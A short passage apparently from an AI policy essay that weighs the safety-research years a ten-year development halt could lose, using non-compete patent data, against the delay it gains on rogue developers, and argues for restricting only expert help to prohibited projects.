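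If safety research slowed by as much as patenting did after American states tightened their non-compete laws, between 16 and 32 per cent, a ten-year halt would lose between 1.6 and 3.2 years of safety work. That is more than the delay the restrictions would gain against most of the developers in the table. The years lost and gained aren't fully comparable, because a rogue developer who succeeded in the second year would end both the halt and the safety work. But the potential loss does strengthen the case for restricting only the help that experts give to prohibited projects.
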